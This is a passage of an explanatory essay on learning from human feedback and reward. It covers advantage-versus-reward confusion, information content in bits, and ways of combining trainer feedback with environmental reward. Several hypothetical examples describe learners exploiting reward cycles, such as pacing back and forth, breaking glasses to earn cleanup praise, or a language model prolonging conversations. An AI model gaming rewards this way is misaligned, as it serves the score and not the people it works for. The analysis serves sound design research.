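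In practice the estimate contains errors, and errors in its overall level matter most. Since comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal an added constant, the highest value in a state may end up above or below 0. Suppose the fitted values in the corridor are all 0.2 too high. Going right is now worth 0.2 in both cells, and going left in B is worth 0.01. Then:

Finishing from B: 0.2

Pacing from B: (0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.81) = 1

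The learner paces again, although the estimate still ranks the actions in each cell correctly. Any constant above about 0.11 has this effect. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate moves right whatever the constant is.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tests how often this matters, using comparisons that a program generated from the regret model. The paper predicts that a learner that adds up the estimates without discounting will never finish if any loop brings a gain, and will always finish if every loop brings a loss, even in a task where it would do better to keep going. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, adding up the estimates performed differently from taking the highest one in only 75, and 73 of those fitted the prediction.

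So the mistake is often harmless, at least in small grids with ideal judges. The researchers also tried two ways of correcting the level. One subtracts the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates there, so the best action is worth exactly 0. In 90 grid worlds, this removed any difference in performance between adding up the estimates and taking the highest. If the trainer gives +1 for steps to the right and 0 for steps back, the subtraction would turn her feedback into 0 and −1, and pacing back and forth would no longer accumulate reward. But the researchers advise against it, because if people choose by partial return, the subtraction discards real differences between states and may change the best policy.

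The other correction was to let clips continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. A constant added to every step before the end then no longer cancels out, because clips that finish early have fewer of those steps. This moved the highest estimate in each state only part of the way to 0, and the learner could still have an arbitrary bias towards finishing or continuing.

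The same problem could arise in long conversations with a language model. Developers usually train the model to maximise the reward model's score for its next answer, which amounts to a gamma of 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an answer also affects the rest of the conversation. But if the score estimates the optimal advantage, the judges have already taken those effects into account, and the scores don't need to be added up. A developer who did add them up would first have to choose their zero point. Raising every score by 1 wouldn't change which of two answers scores higher, but it would add 10 points to a conversation of ten answers and only 2 to a conversation of two, which would encourage the model to keep the user talking.

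## How much information each signal carries, and about what

Learners trained by people often improve much sooner than learners trained on reward alone. TAMER, for instance, reached its best Tetris play in far fewer games than the programs that learned from the score. This may be because a person's feedback carries more information than a reward. It may carry hundreds of thousands of times as much, or no more at all, depending on the task and on what the learner already knows. Feedback and reward may also carry information about different things, because a trainer can report only what she believes and wants.

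### Counting in bits

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with four possible actions. Exactly one action at each step is correct, and the learner has no idea which. The learner reaches the next step even after a mistake. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible policies.

Entropy measures uncertainty. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so halving the possibilities removes 1 bit. Here the learner starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about each step, and specifying the whole policy takes 20 bits. The mutual information between a signal and the policy is the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the policy.

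Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 if all ten actions were correct and 0 otherwise. A learner that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. A success removes all 20 bits of uncertainty, but a failure rules out only one policy and removes about 0.0000014 bits. The average is:

(1 / 1,048,576) × 20 + (1,048,575 / 1,048,576) × 0.0000014 ≈ 0.00002 bits per attempt

Now suppose a person who knows the correct policy says "good" or "bad" after every step. A quarter of the time she says "good", which removes both bits of uncertainty about that step. Otherwise she says "bad", which leaves three actions and removes log2(4/3), or 0.415 bits:

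0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits per step

Over ten steps, the human's feedback provides 8.1 bits, about 400,000 times as much as the success signal. If the learner then repeats the approved actions and replaces the others with new ones, the second attempt provides an average of 6.9 bits and the third 5.0, for a total of 20 bits. The learner therefore knows the whole policy after at most three attempts. With only the success signal, a learner that tries a different policy each time needs about half a million attempts on average.

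People make mistakes. If each of her labels is right only 80% of the time, she says "good" to 35% of random actions, including some wrong ones. Each label then has an entropy of 0.93 bits, but 0.72 bits of that comes from her mistakes and would remain even for someone who knew the correct policy. The other 0.21 bits per step, or 2.1 per attempt, is information about the policy, which is about three-quarters less than error-free labels would carry.

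### When reward carries as much as a critique

The success signal carries little information because it comes only at the end and a random learner almost always fails. If the environment gives 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one, it provides the same information as the perfect critique. Even a single end score that counts the correct steps carries 2.5 bits, slightly more than ten critiques combined when each is right 80% of the time.

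| Signal, for one attempt by a random learner | Average information about the policy |
|---|---|
| Success or failure at the end | 0.00002 bits |
| "Good" or "bad" after each step, right 80% of the time | 2.1 bits |
| Number of correct steps, given at the end | 2.5 bits |
| "Good" or "bad" after each step, always right | 8.1 bits |
| Reward of 1 or 0 after each step | 8.1 bits |
| The correct action, given after each step | 20 bits |

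The learner's own knowledge matters as much as the timing. Suppose it already knows nine of the ten steps and is undecided between two actions at the last. It succeeds half the time, so the success signal carries 1 bit. A perfect critique of all ten steps also carries 1 bit, because the learner already knew what the other nine labels would be. If it is instead equally unsure about every step, with a 93% chance of acting correctly at each, it still succeeds half the time, but the critique carries 3.5 bits. The critique is then 3.5 times as informative as the success signal, compared with 400,000 times for the random learner.

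A program with the same knowledge as a human teacher could say "good" and "bad" at the same moments and provide the same number of bits. People are useful as teachers in such tasks because they often know the correct action before the outcome is visible.

The same arithmetic applies to language models trained on whether their final answers are correct. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that each verdict carries 1 bit if the model solves a problem in half its attempts, 0.81 bits if it solves it in two of eight, and 0.54 bits if it solves it in one of eight. Verdicts on problems that the model always or never solves carry no information.

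Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses a similar estimate to predict how much of a model needs to change during such training. The researchers trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so at one bit per answer the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. The smallest set they tried, about 3 million numbers, worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. This fits the estimate, but it shows only that the training needs little storage, not how many bits the model learned.

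Thinking Machines Lab contrasts reinforcement learning, which it says provides about one bit per answer, with supervised learning, in which every token of an example provides information. But according to a comment by Susan Zhang in *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post on the debate, this limit comes from giving one binary reward for a whole answer, not from reinforcement learning itself. Rewards for intermediate steps or single tokens can provide more information.

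*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes it as puzzling that a signal carrying so little information improves language models so much. This may be partly because the models start with so much knowledge. If earlier training has narrowed the choice to a few ways of solving a problem, it takes only a few bits to pick one. A learner that had to find the method from scratch would be more like the random learner in the ten-step task.

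### Measuring what people provide

It is harder to say how many bits a real person's judgement carries, but the form of the answer sets an upper limit. A choice between two clips carries at most 1 bit, and a rating on a scale with n levels carries at most log2(n). In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), participants rated robots on scales they chose themselves, which had between 4 and 12 levels, so the limits ranged from 2 to 3.6 bits. Participants used some levels far more often than others, which lowers the average information per rating. For example, if someone with a five-level scale gives 60% of the clips the same rating and divides the rest evenly among the other levels, her ratings have an entropy of 1.8 bits, compared with 2.3 if she used all five equally.

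More informative answers usually take longer to give. *Beyond Labels* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a program to classify words by sentiment. A person who labels one word provides at most 1 bit and takes about 4.4 seconds. If she also selects the word from a list of four, the limit rises to about 3 bits and the time to 6.5 seconds. To reach 75% accuracy, the program needed 1,310 answers when the person only labeled words and 468 when she also selected them. The number of answers falls by nearly two-thirds, but the total time falls by just under half, from about 95 minutes to 51. These times come from a model based on crowdsourced experiments, and the bits are theoretical maximums.

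*On the informativeness of supervision signals* (2023) describes the same trade-off for labelling pictures. The label "most likely a dog, but it could be a wolf" carries more information than "dog" but costs more to collect. A verbal critique can carry even more, and Song and colleagues place it between a scalar reward and a full demonstration.

How much information a person's answer carries also depends on the question. If she likes two clips equally and picks one at random, her answer has 1 bit of entropy but carries no information about what she wants. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) therefore selects comparisons by how much the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the person's reward function. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) tested this approach with simulated users and with people, including some who judged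 a physical robot. Questions chosen this way sped up learning compared with an older selection method. They also led to fewer wrong answers and fewer "About Equal" replies, especially early on.

### Facts the teacher doesn't know

In the ten-step task, suppose the teacher knows the correct action at nine of the steps but has no evidence about the last. She still favours one action at that step and praises it every time. The learner soon learns which action she favours, but her preference carries no information about which action is correct. However long she teaches, her feedback can provide only 18 of the 20 bits.

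This is an example of the data-processing inequality. If a fact can reach the learner only through the teacher's beliefs, and her beliefs only through her feedback, then:

information the learner gains about the fact ≤ information in her feedback about it ≤ information in her beliefs about it

No algorithm can overcome this limit by analysing her feedback more cleverly, but the learner may also have a success signal from the environment. Once it has learned the nine steps she knows, it succeeds in a quarter of its attempts by guessing the last one, so the success signal now carries 0.81 bits instead of 0.00002. The learner can then identify the correct action in at most three attempts, even though nobody involved knew it beforehand. This is possible because the reward comes from the measured consequences of the learner's actions, which is what Silver and Sutton mean by a grounded reward.

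The limit applies to what the teacher believes when she gives the feedback, including anything she has learned during the session. Warnell and colleagues' bowling trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback could contain new information from the environment. A teacher who gives feedback before seeing the result can convey only her prediction of it.

The inequality also applies to information, not skill. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so someone who knows the rules has, in this sense, all the information about the best moves, but may still play badly. A learner can surpass its teacher by working out consequences that the teacher hasn't, as Knox and Stone's robots did when they found detours. A teacher can also help without adding information. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves that, in some cases, a trained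 classifier makes fewer errors on processed data than on the original, although processing cannot add information. A person who condenses a long recording into "the third step was bad" may help in the same way, because the learner might otherwise have needed a lot of data to find that step.

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) applies the inequality to language models. It argues that a model that learns about a task only through human judgements will keep making some errors, however large it is and however many judgements it gets, unless those judgements contain everything relevant about the right answer. A separate source of information, such as testing whether a program works, can reduce or eliminate these errors.

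His theorem assumes part of its conclusion, because one premise is that the model that best fits human judgements isn't the model that performs best. The experiments are also less convincing than the inequality. In a test with pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, a score standing in for human judgement picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Combining that score with an equally weighted correctness check raised this to 98.3%. The check alone scored 100% because it compared each solution with the known answer. On real preference data, reward models trained on people's choices agreed with new choices only 40% to 44% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so it reflects the limits of these small models more than the limits of human knowledge.

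### Wishes the reward function omits

A reward function can't teach everything either. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each clean room, and its owner doesn't want it in her bedroom while she sleeps, but the designer left this rule out. The robot gets the same points for cleaning the bedroom whether or not she objects, so a million nights of reward carry 0 bits about the rule. If she says "bad" the first time it wakes her, the robot immediately gets some information about the rule, though she may need to explain that she objects to the timing and not the cleaning.

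The data-processing inequality applies here too, because the owner's wishes can reach the reward function only through what somebody told the designer or the system. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a designer sends a message about the true reward, and the agent uses it to construct a substitute to maximise. If the message is k bits long, the substitute can contain at most k bits of information about the true reward. For example, a system that learns what people want from 1,000 comparisons gets at most 1,000 bits. The paper argues that ensuring safe behaviour would take an impractically large number of bits.

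A reward function can therefore reveal facts about the world that its designer didn't know, but not wishes that its designer failed to include. Human feedback is better at revealing wishes than facts. The owner may know nothing about motors or floor polish, but nobody knows better than she does whether she wants the robot in her bedroom. She also doesn't need to list all her wishes beforehand, because she can object when something bothers her. This is little help if the first thing she objects to does serious damage.

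Kharyal and colleagues offer some evidence that people judge more than an environment's reward function measures. Eight people rated short videos of simulated robots, and the researchers used 100 ratings per person for each task. Seven of them rated Reacher, in which a robot arm must move its tip to a target and keep it there, and six rated Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must hop forwards without falling. The clips came from all stages of an agent's training, so the performances ranged from hopeless to competent. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar environmental returns, which a program that rates by return would have rated similarly. The researchers see this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the environment's reward misses.

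People consider where a clip starts and ends as well as its return, as Knox and colleagues found, so two clips with equal returns may deserve different ratings. But a tired or inconsistent rater would also rate similar clips differently. The researchers who collected the ratings show the pattern in graphs but don't give a statistic that would separate preference from error. Asking people to rate the same clips twice would help, since preferences should reappear more often than errors. Participants had also read guidance on good behaviour, which said, for instance, that slow and controlled movements of the arm were better than fast, unstable ones. Some of the extra information in their ratings may have come from the researchers.

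Kharyal and colleagues then trained robots on the ratings. Their method takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by the returns the reward model predicts, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The loss is 0 whenever the order is right, so the model doesn't have to learn how much better a 2 is than a 1. Reacher robots trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on ratings computed from the return, so people's ratings must have followed the return fairly closely overall. But the researchers measured success by the environment's own reward, which can't show whether the robots learned any other preferences.

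### Mistakes, bias and repetition

Random mistakes remove more information than their frequency suggests. A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit if the person never errs, 0.71 bits if she errs 5% of the time, and 0.53 bits if she errs 10% of the time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found mistake rates in this range among people who compared clips of games. Mistakes at these rates made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

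If the mistakes are independent, the learner can recover the lost information by collecting more judgements. Kharyal and colleagues show that, with noisy ratings, their loss function is lowest when clips are ranked by average rating. The learner can therefore find the right order even if many ratings are wrong, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. If a bias gives a poor clip a higher average than a good one, more ratings only reinforce the wrong order.

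Biased feedback can carry more information than feedback with fewer errors. Suppose a lenient teacher in the ten-step task praises every correct action and 40% of the wrong ones. She mislabels 30% of a random learner's actions, yet her feedback carries 2.6 bits per attempt, compared with 2.1 from the teacher whose labels are wrong 20% of the time, because any action she calls "bad" is certain to be wrong. The learner has to know that she is lenient to use this information. A teacher who praises everything provides no information about the policy, whatever the learner knows about her.

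A learner that trusts false feedback can end up worse off than if it had ignored the feedback. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) compares neural networks trained with 40% of their labels wrong to 292 people who had to keep track of which choice was rewarded as it changed. Both came to follow the feedback more closely than the truth. People recovered, but networks with no safeguard against memorising the errors did not.

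Repeated judgements of the same action also add less information than the first. One label that is right 80% of the time carries 0.21 bits, and two carry 0.36 bits if the teacher's mistakes are independent. More independent labels would bring the total closer to 0.81 bits. But if the later labels repeat the belief behind the first, the total stays at 0.21 bits, even after a hundred labels. A second teacher who formed her own opinion can therefore add more information than many repetitions by the first.

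But dependence can also add information. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) models a person who prefers either apples or bananas and is still finding out which action leads to which fruit. An observer learns nothing about her taste from her first choice but something from her second, because she tends to repeat the action if she liked the fruit and switch if she didn't. In the model, this is true even when the outcome is pure chance, although the choices of someone who already knew that would reveal nothing. The model is about people's own choices rather than their feedback to a learner, but a trainer who is still forming her opinion may likewise reveal something when she changes her feedback.

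## Where feedback should enter a learner that also receives reward

A trainer and a reward function supply different information, so a learner may do best with both. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed. They consider environmental reward flawless, since it defines success, but say it carries little information. They wanted a learner that improves as fast as TAMER at first and ends up as good as one trained on reward. The designer of such a learner has to decide where in the algorithm the feedback should go.

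Adding a person's feedback to the reward can create positive reward cycles, because the learner sums the feedback over time. Cederborg and colleagues point out that, to prevent this, a trainer would have to make the punishment for causing a problem outweigh all the praise for limiting the damage. If a household robot's owner gives −1 for a broken glass and +1 for each of the three pieces the robot picks up, the robot gains +2 overall and has a reason to break another glass.

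In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods and separates those that add a signal to the task's reward, those that replace the reward, and those that guide the learner without changing the reward. In these terms, Cobot and RLHF replace the reward. A learner that keeps its environmental reward can either add the feedback to that reward or use the feedback as guidance.

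### Five entry points

Suppose a trainer has already taught a TAMER agent, so the designer has a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts her feedback on any action. A weight, β, sets how much influence the model has. In reward shaping, the learner trains on:

new reward = environmental reward + β × Ĥ(s, a)

The designer could instead add the prediction to the value estimate, which Knox and Stone call Q augmentation:

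Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a)

The learner uses Q′ both to choose actions and to update its estimates. Each update depends on the difference between what the learner expected and what it found, and Q augmentation changes that difference by:

β × [γ × Ĥ(next state, next action) − Ĥ(s, a)]

This resembles potential-based shaping, except that the potential depends on the action as well as the state. If Q is a table that starts at 0, this has the same effect as starting its entries at β × Ĥ and correcting them through experience.

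A third option is to leave the reward and the updates alone and use the model only in the choice of action. In action biasing, the learner takes the action with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a)

It then updates Q from the environmental reward as usual.

The feedback can also enter through the exploration strategy, the rule for trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Control sharing works like this:

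with probability β: take the action with the highest Ĥ

otherwise: choose an action as usual

in both cases: update Q from the environmental reward

The boundary between these last two entry points is not sharp, since action biasing also steers exploration towards actions the trainer favours.

Finally, a learner that adjusts its policy directly can use feedback in the policy gradient. COACH puts feedback in place of the advantage. A learner that also receives reward could combine them:

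change in θ = learning rate × [advantage estimated from reward + β × feedback] × (gradient of π(s, a)) / π(s, a)

If the trainer's feedback follows the advantage, both terms push the policy in the same direction. Otherwise, β has to shrink for the reward to determine the final policy.

### Why guidance can fade

The corridor shows why it matters whether feedback enters through the reward or through action choice. Suppose entering the goal still brings an environmental reward of 1, and the trainer gives +1 for each step to the right and 0 for each step back. If her feedback is weighted by β and added to the reward, then with a gamma of 0.9, finishing from B is worth 1 + β, while stepping back and forth forever is worth 4.74β. Once β is above about 0.27, pacing becomes the optimal policy, even though the trainer has praised only correct steps.

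The designer can reduce β over time, but the learner's table keeps the old totals. If β drops from 1 to 0 after the learner has learned to pace, the table still holds 4.74 for turning back in B and 2 for finishing. Even if each update moves an entry all the way to its new target, the learner turns back about nine more times before it finishes.

Action biasing is safer, even when the trainer is wrong. Suppose the trainer wrongly prefers left in A, so that Ĥ is 1 for left and 0 for right. As long as the learner occasionally tries both actions, Q-learning still arrives at the environment's own values of 0.81 for left and 0.9 for right, because its updates depend on the reward and the next state, not on why the learner chose the action. With these values, the learner prefers left only while β is above 0.09. If β starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% after each attempt, the learner prefers right after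 120 attempts.

Fading guidance carries some risk. If the learner follows its trainer so closely that it never tries an alternative, its table will contain no evidence that the alternative is better.

### Knox and Stone's combinations

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining a TAMER model with environmental reward in the mountain car task, where each step before the goal costs 1 point. They used models from two of their 19 earlier trainers, one whose car had performed about averagely and one whose car had been the best. The learner was Sarsa(λ), and each run lasted 500 attempts. With low starting values for Q, the methods compared as follows on total reward over the run:

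| Use of the trainer's model | Did its influence decay? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Yes | Best with both models |
| Control sharing | Yes | Second best |
| Reward shaping | Yes | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone with both models |
| Q augmentation | No | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone with both models |
| Training Q to match Ĥ at the start | No | Not consistently better than Sarsa(λ) alone |
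| Potential-based shaping | No | Least effect of all |
| Adding "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | No | Better with the best model, much worse with the average one |
| Adding Ĥ to the learner's inputs | No | Worse than Sarsa(λ) alone with both models |

Only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward than the best trainer's TAMER car did by itself.

Potential-based shaping failed even though it is the method with a mathematical guarantee. Knox and Stone used the highest predicted feedback in each state as its potential. In the corridor, a trainer who says "good" to every step to the right gives both A and B a potential of 1, so moving from one to the other earns no extra reward. Knox and Stone suggest that human feedback mostly indicates which action is better within a state, and little about which state is better. However, the trainers may have adapted to TAMER,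 which does not use comparisons between states.

The table also shows a weakness in the experiment. The three methods whose influence decayed were all among the four that did best, so they may have succeeded as much because their influence faded as because of where the feedback entered the learner. Knox and Stone noted that gentle influence, slowly removed, was associated with good results.

Starting values mattered too. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when every entry in Q started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step loses a point. But this start works poorly with feedback. When the learner follows the trainer's advice, the values of the recommended actions fall from 0 towards their true level, while the actions the trainer would have rejected look better because the learner hasn't tried them and their values are still 0. Almost every combination worked better when Q started at about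 −120, roughly the total reward from a slow but competent run.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the comparison with the four most successful methods and added a second task, cart pole, in which a cart must move to keep an attached pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both Sarsa(λ) and TAMER on total reward and on performance at the end of the run. Q augmentation also beat both in cart pole, but by significantly less. Reward shaping made no significant difference there, even at the best weight they tried.

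The weight on reward shaping had decayed in this experiment too, so fading alone cannot explain why the other methods succeeded. Action biasing and control sharing were also the easiest to set up, because they worked over a wider range of weights. Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with updates to Q. They tested the methods on two small control problems, and one of the researchers trained the model for cart pole.

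### Teaching during practice

In those experiments, the trainer had finished before the learner began to collect reward. If she can step in at any time, a weight that decays from the start may be close to 0 when she does. Knox and Stone therefore made β depend on where and how recently she had been teaching. The learner keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each region of the task. This number rises while she trains the learner in that region and decays while she doesn't, and β is proportional to the number for the current situation. If she corrects the car on the left-hand hill, her feedback temporarily has more influence there, while the car's behaviour on the right-hand hill still depends on what it has learned from reward.

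They tried this with action biasing and control sharing, starting training either at once or after 20 to 25 attempts of ordinary practice. Every combination did better than Sarsa(λ) alone, and even the weakest earned almost twice as much reward. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was again one of the researchers. A further comparison allowed for the different starting times by measuring performance from the moment training started. The learners that had practised first did better in three of four cases and about equally well in the fourth. So a trainer who arrives late doesn't need to make the learner start again.

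Judah and colleagues separated the two activities completely, with critique sessions between periods of practice. According to Knox and Stone's account, the critiques enter as a loss that counts against candidate policies, and the system itself works out how much weight they deserve. In outline, the learner looks for a policy with a high score on:

return estimated from practice − weight × disagreement with the critiques

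The learner uses both the critique and its own practice as standards for choosing among policies, so it can never collect the critique as a reward by repeating a step. But the results were mixed. Some participants found the system frustrating, and Judah and colleagues concluded that it should be more interactive.

### Labels that are rare or wrong

A decaying weight treats all feedback alike, whether the trainer is reliable or not. Advise instead weighs the labels against what the learner has found out from reward:

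probability of taking an action ∝ probability that it is optimal according to reward × probability that it is optimal according to the labels

Suppose a label with a consistency of 0.8 wrongly marks "right" as a mistake in the corridor. If the learner has no other evidence, it gives "right" a probability of 20%. If environmental reward has already made it 99% sure of "right", the same label lowers the probability only to 96%. Feedback therefore has less influence as evidence from reward accumulates, and nobody has to choose a schedule for reducing it.

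Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid and Frogger on a four-by-four grid. They varied how often a simulated teacher gave labels and how often those labels were right. Each result is an average over 500 runs of 300 games. In the table, 0 means that feedback did not change the learner's total reward, and a negative number means that feedback lowered it. The first number is for Pac-Man and the second is for Frogger.

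| Feedback | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always right | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.45 |
| After 10% of actions, always right | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| After 50% of actions, right 80% of the time | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| After every action, right 55% of the time | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

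Advise performed best in six of the eight cases. When the labels were only slightly more accurate than chance, it did about as well as a learner with no feedback, while the other methods did much worse than that learner in Pac-Man.

Control sharing, which had done so well for Knox and Stone, failed worst. In this version, one label was enough to give the feedback full control of the choice of action for a while, even when the learner's own experience strongly supported a different action. With action biasing, a large difference in Q can still override the label. So the safety of using feedback to choose actions also depends on whether the learner can weigh that feedback against other evidence.

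Reward shaping produced the loops expected from the corridor example. In Frogger, the learner could get stuck in an endless loop if a label was worth more than 1 point, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep the value at 1, even though winning is worth 500 points. In Pac-Man, a label could be worth 100 points, but only because the ghost interrupted the loops, in which Pac-Man moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near.

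However, the comparison favours Advise. The researchers told it how consistent the teacher really was, but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. They acknowledge that other settings might have done better and tested some for action biasing, but no single setting suited both more and less accurate teachers. When labels were right 80% of the time, action biasing improved learning in both games even if each label was worth 500 or 1,000 points. When labels were right 55% of the time, using 1,000 points was disastrous in Pac-Man, and ignoring the feedback was best.

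The simulated teacher also followed Advise's assumptions about teachers. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the environmental reward for all but one, so that only one remained optimal. A teacher who gave numerical feedback or responded to the learner's progress might have produced a different ranking.

In a larger version of Frogger, with a six-by-six grid and four cars, Advise still helped, but the other three methods had almost no effect at their old settings because their influence faded long before the learner had seen enough of the game. The drawback of a fixed schedule is that how fast the influence should fade depends on how long the task takes to learn, which the designer usually doesn't know beforehand.

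The labels that Cederborg and colleagues collected from people also helped when combined with reward. Q-learning alone eventually found an optimal policy on both of their boards, so the human labels made learning faster without improving the final result. The study compared sources of labels under the same rule, so it doesn't show whether the same labels would have done worse as rewards.

### Larger tasks and real robots

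A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't use a table of labels for each state. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the table with a neural network that estimates from noisy labels whether an action is optimal. They keep the feedback out of the reward and combine the network's output with a reinforcement learner. In simulation, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on average. DQN-TAMER, from Zhang and colleagues, also keeps the feedback out of the reward. It trains a deep TAMER agent and a deep Q-learning agent side by side and averages their policies.

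The most thorough recent example uses real robots, though people intervene instead of giving critiques. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a robot arm receives a reward for completing its task and a small penalty for each step. A person watches and takes over the controls when the arm goes wrong. The intervention never changes the reward, but it enters the learner in two other places.

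One is the value estimate. The learner compares every action with a reference action learned from successful human control:

value of an action = value of the reference action + relative advantage of the action

When the person takes over, training lowers the relative advantage of up to ten actions that the robot took just before, until on average they score below the reference action by at least the penalty for one step. Training treats the takeover only as evidence that these actions were worse than what she would have done. The task's reward still mostly determines how good the reference action is, although the person can also set a situation's value directly by marking it as beyond recovery.

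The other place for feedback is the search for a better policy. The person's actions define a region of similar actions, within which the robot can choose the one with the highest estimated value. If the policy moves outside that region, the learner overrides the estimates and pulls it back.

After 20 demonstrations and further training, the robot succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of attempts at five tasks, including inserting a plug and routing two cables. The best of three other methods reached 5% on each of those two tasks. Removing the effect on value estimates lowered success at cable routing from 95.0% to 46.7%, and removing the region lowered it by 18.3 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the researchers also penalised the robot for departing from the reference action inside the region. It reached 45% success after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. Each figure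 comes from a single training run.

These results support using human guidance to narrow the search and reward to choose within it. They don't show that adding the interventions to the reward would have been worse, because none of the three other methods did that. They also show that guidance can hurt performance if it never fades. In the gear-fitting task, removing the region raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the time taken, perhaps because inconsistent corrections had ruled out better movements.

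Language models can separate feedback from reward in a similar way. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, the model uses the critique to revise its answer, but whether it learns from the revision depends on the reward for correctness. A misleading critique may therefore waste an attempt, but it cannot make a wrong answer earn that reward.

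## Whether human judgement or measured consequences should lead

When a trainer's guidance conflicts with environmental reward, most learners that combine the two ultimately follow the reward. This makes sense if the reward defines success, as it does for a mathematics problem with a known answer. Following the reward is harder for an assistant that gives health advice, because nobody has a reward function for good advice. Its developers can ask experts to judge the advice, or they can measure what happens to the people who follow it. If the experts like advice that makes people less healthy, the developers have to choose which signal the assistant should learn from.

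### The case against prejudgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that measured consequences should lead. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its effects. Suppose an unusual exercise plan would work better than the standard one, but the expert doubts it and gives it a low rating. The assistant then learns to stop suggesting it. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the learner can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

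A grounded reward avoids this problem because it comes from what happens after the action. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's reward could be the student's exam results. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through trial and error with software that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play.

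In both cases the reward defined success exactly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents never progressed from such closed problems to open-ended ones, where the rewards seem ill-defined. They expect the next agents to do so because these agents will be able to act in the real world and observe the results.

Silver and Sutton also argue from history that a learner that only imitates or pleases experts would be stuck with the errors of its time. An agent that learned from expert answers 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one that did so 300 years ago might have explained them in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments.

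Human judgement limits what an agent can learn only when the rater cannot see a strategy's merit. An expert can often recognise a good plan that she couldn't have devised, and the bowling agents in Warnell and colleagues' study mostly outscored the people who trained them.

Grounded rewards can also come from people. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence, while a baker who rates the recipe after reading it is prejudging, even if both give the same score. Silver and Sutton distinguish the two by whether the person has experienced the result, so they would presumably accept much of the feedback from the bowling trainers, who waited to see how many pins fell.

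### Letting users choose the measurements

An assistant that maximised one fixed measurement would be of little use to people with different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would compute the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report her satisfaction, and the network would use her reports to adjust how it combined the measurements.

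Suppose the reward starts at 1 point for every extra 1,000 steps and 1 point for every extra hour of sleep. The assistant finds that a midnight walk adds 3,000 steps but removes an hour of sleep, for a net gain of 2 points, so it recommends midnight walks. The user complains that she is exhausted. The network raises the value of an hour of sleep to 4 points, so the walk now loses 1 point overall and the assistant stops recommending it.

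Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. The upper level optimises for the user's satisfaction, and the lower level optimises the measurements. One complaint can redirect a lot of learning, because the assistant doesn't need the user to rate each recommendation. Human judgement therefore still leads in their proposal, but it applies to the choice of goal rather than to each action.

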